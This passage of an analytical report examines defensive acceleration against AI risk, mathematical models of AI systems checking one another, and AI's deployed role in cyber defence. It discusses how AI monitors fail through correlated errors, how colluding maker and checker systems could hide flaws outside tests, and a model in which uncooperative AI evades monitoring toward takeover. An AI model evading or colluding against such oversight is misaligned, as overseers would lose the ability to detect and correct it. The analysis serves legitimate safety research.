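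Buterin expects some flaws to survive even if AI becomes very good at finding them. People's intentions are complicated, so a specification may not describe what they want. For example, a hospital's access system could follow its rules perfectly and still lock out a doctor in an emergency that its designers did not foresee. He also expects developers to use better tools to write more code rather than safer code where security seems less important, which could leave an organisation with far more software than its staff can read.

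Even so, depending on AI for maintenance is usually less serious than depending on it for every response. A verified program runs whether or not the AI that wrote it is available. Its owner can often wait for a person to review a change, or for another supplier to make it, but not when an attacker has already found a new flaw.

Hardened systems can also become insecure over time. Buterin himself has warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets and private communications (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By early December, US government agencies and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Anthropic, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). If a proof of a program's security assumes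 that attackers cannot break its encryption, the program can become insecure even though the proof remains valid.

Whether people can keep hardening up to date depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an organisation has 400 systems, and an engineer needs a day to check and renew the protection on each. If the protection lasts five years, this takes 80 days of work a year, about a third of one job. If it lasts a month, it takes 4,800 days a year, or about 22 full-time engineers. An organisation that could not hire them would probably hand the work to AI, and its one-time hardening would in effect become standing defence.

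### A stronger state or a trusted company

Some people think only a powerful central body can defend against advanced AI. Buterin discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and then make China accept limits on its computing hardware. He also considers the "freedom tag", a hypothetical device that everyone would wear and that would constantly upload sound and video for machines to interpret.

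The case for central defence is strongest where one person could harm everyone. A town can filter its own air, but it cannot stop a laboratory elsewhere from making a new virus. A state can inspect the laboratory and pay for defences that poorer towns cannot afford.

Buterin replies that a powerful AI could subvert a central defence system and use it to attack. Kulveit and colleagues give another reason for caution when they warn about states that no longer need their people, but their warning concerns automated force and surveillance rather than public spending. A government could pay for clean air in schools and software repairs at water companies without gaining much power over anyone. Inspecting laboratories is harder to reconcile with decentralisation, although it does not require watching the whole population.

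Companies can claim a similar protective role. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises Scott Alexander's "Plan C", in which safety-minded AI companies would race ahead of the others, pause together shortly before AI became dangerous, make it safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin fears that if several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others' progress as a threat.

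Alexander's position makes sense if some company is bound to get ahead and the only choice is which one. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, it is also a second-best plan, since Alexander still supports a global pause. But Plan C gives everyone outside the leading companies little protection if those companies are wrong about their own AI, while hardening would help whoever wins the race.

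### Gated and open access

A narrower dispute is over who should have AI that can find software flaws, since both defenders and attackers can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their systems first. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, accepts that this may have been the right choice for a first model of its kind. But it argues that lasting restrictions would give a few companies and US agencies control over AI while drawing money and attention away from better defences.

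The article cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only six to nine months behind the leading closed ones. Counting from April, an open model with Mythos's abilities would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The article also reports that the US administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's infrastructure. Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and the organisations that handle repairs already struggle with the number of reports.

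The best reply is that even six months can do lasting good if defenders use the time to make systems harder to attack. When a company uses a restricted model to repair a popular browser, it protects millions of people who never had access to the model. A small water company that cannot easily repair its old equipment benefits less. Restricting access also leaves defenders dependent on their supplier and its government, as foreign users learned when US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June.

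Open access removes that dependence, because nobody can take back a model that a hospital already runs on its own computers. But it also gives attackers the model, and nobody can take it back from them either. Buterin argues that if everyone has good tools for finding flaws, developers will use them before releasing software and leave attackers little to find.

This argument is convincing for new software from careful developers, but less convincing for old power and water systems. It hardly applies to biology, where nobody can protect a whole population as quickly as a developer can update a browser. The case for openness therefore depends on how quickly the defenders in each field can use what the model finds.

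Buterin has also suggested a compromise for the most powerful models, according to EconoTimes: splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between countries so that no single organisation holds them all. This would make the model harder to seize, but if every part were essential, any one country could stop the others from using it.

Buterin does not expect a balance of power to maintain itself. The share of the Ethereum network running Prysm, then the dominant software, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He worries that with superintelligent AI, the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

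### Slowing AI instead

Others think that no defence will be enough. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that every alternative he knows of to handing control to AI is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If they are right, defensive acceleration might do harm by making people feel safe enough to carry on developing it.

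Slowing AI development would also weaken the pressure to delegate to AI, since defenders would not have to keep up with ever-faster attackers. It would not remove that pressure, because attackers already have AI that works at machine speed and would keep it even if new models were halted. Hospitals and banks would still need to repair their software and decide how much to automate.

Buterin himself supports slowing down, because he thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He objects to relying on delay alone, because military organisations would push for exemptions and others might cheat.

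The idea gained prominent supporters in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called on leading AI companies to slow their progress. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House resisted it. Hardening does not require all of them to agree, but it would benefit from any delay they achieved, because repairs last longer when attackers' tools improve more slowly.

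### When it would reduce both risks

Defensive acceleration would make both a takeover and a gradual loss of control less likely if hardening prevented enough attacks that people could properly supervise the responses to the rest. The hardening would have to last long enough for people to renew it, and they would have to understand its specifications and tests. It would also have to reach defenders with old equipment and little money. Standing defences would still be necessary, but they could inform people instead of acting for them, or act at machine speed only within an action envelope. Defensive acceleration would also require that no company, government or AI system be far enough ahead to break through everyone's defences at once.

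Defensive acceleration would trade the risk of an AI seizing power for the risk of eroding human control if most of the money went into AI systems that make ongoing decisions. A defender might well prefer these systems, since an automated security service can start work today, while replacing a water company's old equipment could take years. The service might stop many attacks that would otherwise help an AI seize power. But if the company then put off replacing the equipment and let its analysts go, the service would become harder to switch off with each year it worked.

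## Mathematical models of AI checking AI

When AI systems write code or respond to attacks faster than people can review, an organisation can have a second AI system check the first, as AI companies already do with monitors. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares two extreme cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, ten protect no better than one, and a single safeguard that failed 1% of the time would fail a tenth as often as all ten together.

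### The coincident-failure formula

Real safeguards fall between these extremes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the cybersecurity researcher Mohamed Chahine Ghanem gives a formula for working out where. It builds on work from 1985 by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Suppose that one system makes something and another checks it:

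- x is one item of work, such as a program to write. Some items come up more often than others, and the averages below allow for this.
- b(x) is the chance that the maker introduces a certain kind of flaw when it handles item x.
- t(x) is the chance that the checker misses the flaw if it is there.

A flaw escapes if the maker introduces it and the checker misses it. For a single item, the chance of both is b(x) × t(x), provided that nothing links the two systems' errors except the item itself. Averaging over all items gives the escape rate:

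P(escape) = average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. It is zero if the checker's miss rate is unrelated to the maker's error rate, and positive if both tend to be high on the same items. Eckhardt and Lee expected a positive covariance even between teams that never communicate, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem expects a larger one when both systems come from the same model family or learned from the same data, because a model tends not to flag the flaws it tends to produce.

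In the following illustration, the maker and the checker each fail on 10% of items overall, but mostly on the hardest tenth.

| | Hardest tenth of items | Other nine-tenths | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker introduces a flaw | 80% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Checker would miss it | 80% | 2.2% | 10% |
| A flaw escapes | 64% | 0.05% | 6.4% |

With independent errors, 10% × 10% = 1% of items would have a flaw that escapes. Here 6.4% do, and the covariance accounts for the extra 5.4 percentage points. The coincident-failure ratio, ρ (rho), divides the observed escape rate by the rate expected under independence:

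ρ = P(escape) / (P(flaw) × P(miss))

P(flaw) and P(miss) are the maker's and the checker's average error rates, so ρ is about 6.4 in this example. A value of 1 means their errors are independent, and a value below 1 means the checker does unusually well on items where the maker does badly.

In the same illustration, a test using randomly planted flaws would mislead, because the checker would catch 90% of them but only 36% of the flaws that the maker actually produces. Ghanem therefore recommends comparing the two rates directly, for each kind of flaw, and repeating the comparison whenever either model changes. Buying the checker from a different company is not enough, because both companies may license the same model or train on the same public code.

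A high ρ does not always mean high risk. Two systems that each fail on 1% of items, with a ρ of 20, would let flaws through on 0.2% of items, while two independent systems that each fail on 10% would let flaws through on 1%. The formula also assumes that the systems do not coordinate. If they colluded, more flaws could escape than the covariance implies, and tests would not reveal this if the systems colluded only outside them.

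### How often AI systems fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they drew the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too large.

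Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from about 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting would have been far more effective if the programs' errors had been independent. The 115 coincidences expected in that case come to about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, so a group of three, which contains three pairs, would have failed about 0.3 times per million tests.

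*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. With five programs, the share of problems solved without any error rose only from 88% to 91%. Mixing models helped most and rewording the request made almost no difference, but no combination beat the best single model.

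Panels of AI judges, which vote on whether another system's answer is good, have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. The panels were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been.

A larger panel would hardly help, because the judges' errors are correlated. By a standard statistical formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on one benchmark. At that level, nine judges are worth about 2.1 independent ones, and a million only about 2.4.

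For catastrophic risks, the most important measure is how often every safeguard fails at once, and average correlations understate it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to the same 3% or so of questions in each of two sets. This rate was far higher than the average correlation between pairs of models implied, though its exact value is uncertain because there were only 22 such questions.

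### Whether better models make better checkers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so they used a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here "chance" means the similarity expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language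 Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models and also found that more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming. Their stronger models made more distinctive errors, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The type of task may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in many ways. Their study also left out the largest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which did test leading models, mostly supports Goel and colleagues. But on one of its two benchmarks, leading Gemini judges shared errors only about as much as open-weight judges did.

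Goel and colleagues worry that as AI mistakes become harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI oversight just when the overseer is more likely to share the mistakes of the AI it checks. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes a similar trend, in which progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the ones it shares with other models. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while shared errors grow from half of the total to nine-tenths. The proportion of errors a second model could catch then falls from half to one-tenth, but shared errors also fall, from 5% of all items to 0.9%.

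A second opinion from AI can therefore lose value even as the whole system becomes more reliable. The risk grows if people respond to the greater reliability by handing over decisions where a single mistake does much more harm.

### People make correlated errors too

Because Knight and Leveson's programmers were human, one could object that replacing an AI checker with a person might not help. Human reviewers also learn from the same textbooks and pick up the same habits. Ghanem replies that reviewers need to be independent only of the system they check, not of one another. People and AI models learn in different ways from different material, so they should tend to miss different things. As indirect evidence, Ghanem cites research on altered inputs that reliably fool AI classifiers but affect people only under severe time pressure, and even then much less.

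*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This suggests that a panel of people would make more varied errors than a panel of AI models, at least in forecasting. But the reply depends on how similar people's errors are to AI models' errors, which the study's figures do not show.

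Human reviewers can also lose their independence. If they see the AI's verdict before forming their own, they may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem suggests that they record a judgement first. Some software also fails differently from a language model. A proof checker, for example, lacks a model's blind spots, although it checks only the properties someone has specified. The objection therefore refutes the claim that only people can provide an independent check, but it does not justify using near-identical AI systems to check one another.

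### A model of the oversight race

The coincident-failure formula describes a maker and a checker at one moment. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of how oversight might change over time as AI systems help build and supervise their successors. Its main author, David Johnston, divides the work AI does in developing AI into two kinds. Cooperative work supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that also support it. Uncooperative work makes successors harder to oversee or correct, and those successors tend to do more uncooperative work.

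The model tracks the uncooperative share of this labour, which starts at 5%. It also tracks the accumulated methods for detecting and fixing misbehaviour, and the accumulated ways in which misbehaviour can escape notice. Time in the model advances with the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar, so the model does not predict dates. The amount of new uncooperative work at each point is:

(1 − fixed fraction) × (leakage + self-reproduction)

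The fixed fraction is the share of all misbehaviour that developers have both detected and corrected, and it starts at about 28%. Leakage is the uncooperative work that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, about 6% of their output in the central estimate. Self-reproduction is the further uncooperative work that existing uncooperative work generates. In the central estimate, uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does.

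Two feedback loops compete. In one, cooperative AI improves monitoring, so developers fix more problems and more of the next generation is cooperative. In the other, uncooperative AI finds ways to evade monitoring, so more of its work survives and it can develop further ways to evade. Even without deliberate evasion, monitoring becomes harder as AI activity increases and grows more complex.

Human labour limits the uncooperative share at first. With five units of human labour to one of AI labour, about 5% of new work is uncooperative under the model's central values, which keeps the share steady. Without the human labour, about 8% of new work would be uncooperative, and the share would then rise, with each increase leading to further increases.

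In the central case, the share settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Any one of these changes would bring it below 10%:

- about half as much leakage from AI systems
- uncooperative work that reproduces at less than 70% of the rate of cooperative work
- about three times as much monitoring
- fixing known problems about six times as fast.

Faster fixing alone could not bring the share below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not detected. Changes such as slower fixing or more leakage can lead to complete takeover by uncooperative systems, usually gradually. Nothing special happens in the model when AI labour overtakes human labour, so there is no single handover for people to prepare for.

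When EleutherAI varied the uncertain values at random, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Misbehaviour that developers observe gives some warning. Among runs where it was no higher than today's level when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. But every good run had a bad one that looked almost the same, so an absence of observed misbehaviour cannot prove that people are in control.

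These percentages are based on weak evidence. The central case assumes that developers now detect half of all misbehaviour, and that uncooperative AI is twice as productive at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring. EleutherAI admits that it has no strong reason for choosing a factor of two. The central case also assumes that all misbehaviour is self-reproducing, although most of today's is not. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%.

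The model also keeps most rates constant, leaves out any change of policy in response to bad news, and assumes that corrections never harm cooperative work. It is least reliable once uncooperative systems are numerous enough to fight back. Anthropic's published results give some support to one of its predictions, that newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same older models. These results make it plausible that current audits miss a good deal of misbehaviour, but they do not test the forecast of 25%.

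### What the models leave out

Neither model measures disempowerment. The formula counts flaws that escape the checks, and EleutherAI leaves gradual disempowerment outside its scope. In both models, the best case is AI oversight that works perfectly, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even then. For example, a hospital's defensive AI and its checker could fail rarely and independently while the staff forgot how to protect the hospital without them.

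The models can show when replacing human review with AI checks would be unsafe. If ρ is high, a company that adds an AI monitor and then stops reviewing the work loses more protection than it would expect from the monitor's test results. If errors are rare and ρ is close to 1, staff can reasonably leave routine checks to the monitor and spend their time on decisions with serious consequences.

Mathematics cannot settle who should decide what the systems are for. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which any number of checkers could misread in the same way. Ghanem argues that people must keep authority over specifications, responsibility for the results and the power to halt the system, but this is a claim about how to organise oversight and does not follow from the formula.

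A model of disempowerment would also need to include what staff can still do themselves and what would be lost by switching the AI off. EleutherAI treats human labour as a fixed quantity, and people in its model never lose skill through lack of practice. The model therefore cannot show whether relying on AI oversight would leave people less able to take over when that oversight failed.

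## AI in cyber defence: what has been deployed

Cyber defence has good records of how much work defenders have handed to AI. The work has five steps: finding flaws in software, repairing them, detecting intrusions, containing them (for instance by locking an account or disconnecting a machine) and restoring service. At the end of 2026, AI systems search for flaws with little human approval, but people still decide most changes to systems in use.

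| Step | What AI does without approval | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Searches code and networks and reports what it finds | Usually, which reports are correct |
| Repairing flaws | Drafts repairs | Whether to accept a repair and when to install it |
| Detecting intrusions | Flags suspicious activity and summarises intelligence about attackers | What an ambiguous warning means |
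| Containing intrusions | Blocks known threats | Most actions that could interrupt a service |
| Restoring service | Little | What to bring back, and when it is safe |

The evidence is much better for finding and repairing flaws than for the other steps. Email filters and antivirus programs have quarantined known threats for decades, so detection and containment were partly automatic long before today's AI. Recovery appears to be the least automated step. Even Cyber Shield, Britain's plan for a national AI defence, lists no recovery function.

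### The AI Cyber Challenge

AI can find and repair software flaws without human help, at least in a contest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and each team built a system to find the flaws, prove they were real and write repairs. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second.

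In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and repaired 11. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost at about $152 a task.

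The repair rate was 68%, or 43 of the 63 planted flaws, according to an editor's note on DARPA's announcement page. The announcement itself describes the 68% as a share "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 of the 54 flaws found would be 80%. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* give 61% because the organisers had first counted 70 planted flaws.

The $152 in the slides is the cost per success, and a success could be a proof that a flaw existed or an assessment of a bug report as well as a repair. The teams spent a total of about $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they repaired (43 planted and 11 real), although seven teams looking for the same flaws duplicated much of the work.

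At the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%, so they improved quickly. But a system scored as soon as its repair passed the organisers' checks. The contest did not test installing repairs on computers in use, such as a hospital's, which is the part of the job that takes defenders longest. The slides also list 11 repairs of real flaws, all in the programming language Java, although the systems had found six real flaws in C.

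### Project Glasswing and the patch wave

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview to partners who used it to look for flaws in software in daily use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers.

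Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-known case. Mozilla used an earlier Anthropic model to fix 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, then fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after an early version of Mythos Preview examined the code. In a statement quoted in Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Mozilla says a team had worked around the clock since February, so the increase reflects a great deal of human effort as well as a better model. These fixes are also the kind of one-time hardening that Buterin hopes for.

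Few open-source projects have a team like Mozilla's. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed about 91% as real and 62% as real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

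Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Many flaws were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some repairs had gone uncounted, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had more work than they could handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right about that, defenders depend less on Anthropic than the publicity suggests.

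Six months later, people still disagreed about the count. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figures from later that month as 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 (12%) confirmed as patched.

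Much of the gap arises because the two sides use different denominators, and the larger one includes findings that nobody has checked. The ledger also lags behind events. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that in September the ledger showed 202 repairs while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that accepts only part of VulnCheck's criticism, notes that outsiders cannot count what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. By any of these counts, though, the model finds flaws in open-source software far faster than people repair them.

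Companies patch flaws faster when they own the code. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own software instead of waiting for volunteers. The delay in open-source projects therefore has as much to do with who is responsible for the code, and who pays them, as with what AI can do.

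The NCSC calls the surge of newly discovered flaws a "patch wave". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system most servers use, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Staff at the organisations that run the software then have to test each patch and find a time to install it.

### A human check that got dropped

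By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck in human capacity. Reviewers had averaged about 1,000 flaws a month over six months, while VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November, or about 6,000 a month. Reviewers would have had to work six times as fast to keep the backlog from growing.

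Anthropic responded with a new service, OSS Scanner, which lets projects opt in to receiving the model's reports without a person reviewing them first (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Pistillo and colleagues describe the incentive this reflects, which is to remove the last human steps.

Human maintainers still sort good reports from bad ones, and they often disagree with the model. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities. For flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A company that let the model set its priorities would rush to fix many flaws that maintainers consider less urgent.

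### Cyber Shield

Britain wants to automate the later steps too. In July 2026 the NCSC set out its plan for Cyber Shield, in which "red" AI agents would probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defended them in real time. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions that it would need:

1. AI that is reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems
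2. agents that can work together securely, either on national operations or under the authority of individual organisations
3. automated discovery and mitigation of flaws, beyond what people could manage
4. sharing of what agents learn, so that one organisation's discovery helps others detect and contain a threat
5. automated scanning of important British networks, to show how exposed the country is
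6. rapid action on a national scale, such as blocking internet domains known to be malicious.

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some of the functions need significant research progress. A government pilot, Project DROMOS, supports the discovery half of the third function. Officials planned it for four weeks, then extended it to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

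In November the government allocated £60 million to a first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, hopes to have the whole system working within five years (Digital Watch, *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*).

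Formal authority over the agents would stay with the organisations that own them, although government bodies and regulators could also set limits on what the agents do. Effective control is less certain. A hospital's agent might be written by a company, run on the NCSC's platform and act on a warning from a bank. If the agent blocked a supplier by mistake, the hospital would have the right to overrule it, but its staff might struggle to work out whether the warning was wrong. One false warning, shared widely, might also cause a correlated failure, in which agents in hundreds of organisations blocked the same harmless service at once.

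Practitioners mostly welcomed the plan but doubted that it would work as fast as promised. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from reaching machine speed in practice, and that public bodies might not be able to afford it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a training company, asked whether anyone would act on what the scanners found, or whether the findings would "disappear into the abyss". In ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, Marriott said the plan would be a significant step forward as part of a well-considered strategy, but not if it led to AI without clear oversight. Glasswing's backlog suggests that whether anyone acts on the findings is a more urgent question than oversight, at least while the agents mainly look for flaws.

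### Why defenders delegate slowly

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) explains why this kind of automation is difficult. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins it with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political. An attacker finds out at once whether a method works, and AI does well on tasks with such a clear signal of success.

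A defender often gets no such signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Defenders can also disrupt the systems they are trying to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives Chismon's examples of a patch that cuts off staff working remotely and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that directors may see little difference between an attack that stops the company's computers and a botched defence that does the same, except that they can reprimand the defender.

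He proposes judging each task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summarising intelligence for an analyst is a good place to start, since a bad summary changes nothing by itself. He thinks making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem, and that organisations should not wait for a solution.

Many of the delays are organisational, and some depend on budget approval, which an AI product cannot give. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when staff can install updates, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

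Letting AI act without approval helps defenders only where a mistaken action would do less harm than the delay it avoids. This is clearly true of locking one employee's account for an hour, but not of shutting down a hospital's records system on a false alarm. Competition may also push defenders towards delegating to AI less strongly than it pushes, for example, online retailers, because the people who would be blamed for an outage have a reason to resist.

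This resistance has drawbacks, however. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. A week later it responded to a test in which two AI models had completed the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. A team that used to test each update for a fortnight can hardly do this without automating some of its decisions.

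### Basic failures

Most of the recent attacks could have been stopped without AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attacks the NCSC described in November exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agency said established good practice could prevent nearly all of what it had seen. A few weeks earlier, Horne had similarly complained that even hackers with links to foreign states often got in through flaws for which a patch had been available for some time.

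Michael Jepson, who leads a team at CybaVerse that tests companies' defences, told Computer Weekly that he often finds weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and badly configured systems. He doubts that an AI agent would flag many of these, because they are failures of process. That seems too pessimistic, since the NCSC warns that attackers' AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, and a defender's AI could run the same search first. But it cannot make a busy organisation act on the result, which still depends on the budgets and approvals that Chismon describes.

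This is fairly good for human control, because stronger login checks and timely software updates protect an organisation without giving an AI system any authority. Staff who understand these measures can also maintain them. An organisation that adopts them first will have fewer emergencies in which it needs AI to act alone.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Chismon's argument is about the near term. Six weeks later, the NCSC said in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems and can install sensors in them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The two positions are compatible because the NCSC also warned that defenders will benefit from this advantage only with investment and disciplined adoption.

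The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer goes further and argues that AI inherently favours defence. Intruders have to deceive to get in and stay hidden, while defenders have to detect them, and Maschmeyer thinks AI is much better at recognising patterns than at inventing deceptions. The NCSC's observations in November partly support him, because the automated attack tools then in use were fast, thorough and cheap but also noisy, and therefore easy to detect. The agency added that future tools might prioritise stealth. If they do, this part of the defenders' advantage will shrink.

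Defenders may also have better access to the best models. NCC Group, a British security company, argues that defenders can use the most capable models openly, whereas attackers have to hide what they are doing. Defenders also share what they learn, which gives models more defensive material to train on. However, the NCSC reports that attackers now combine ready-made tools with cheap and capable open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A better model does not protect a defender who has left a flaw unrepaired for a year, because an attacker can exploit it with an adequate model.

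The balance probably differs between defenders. Mozilla could repair 271 flaws and send the fixes to all its users in one release, so an attacker who then used the same model would have found those flaws closed. A council with old servers and one technician would learn of more flaws than it could repair. This difference matters more than the average for the argument about dependence, because the organisations least able to repair their systems have the most reason to buy an AI service to guard them instead. Glasswing has begun to reach some of these neglected systems. Kovacs reports that Anthropic has enlisted 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial equipment.

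### The Binance theft

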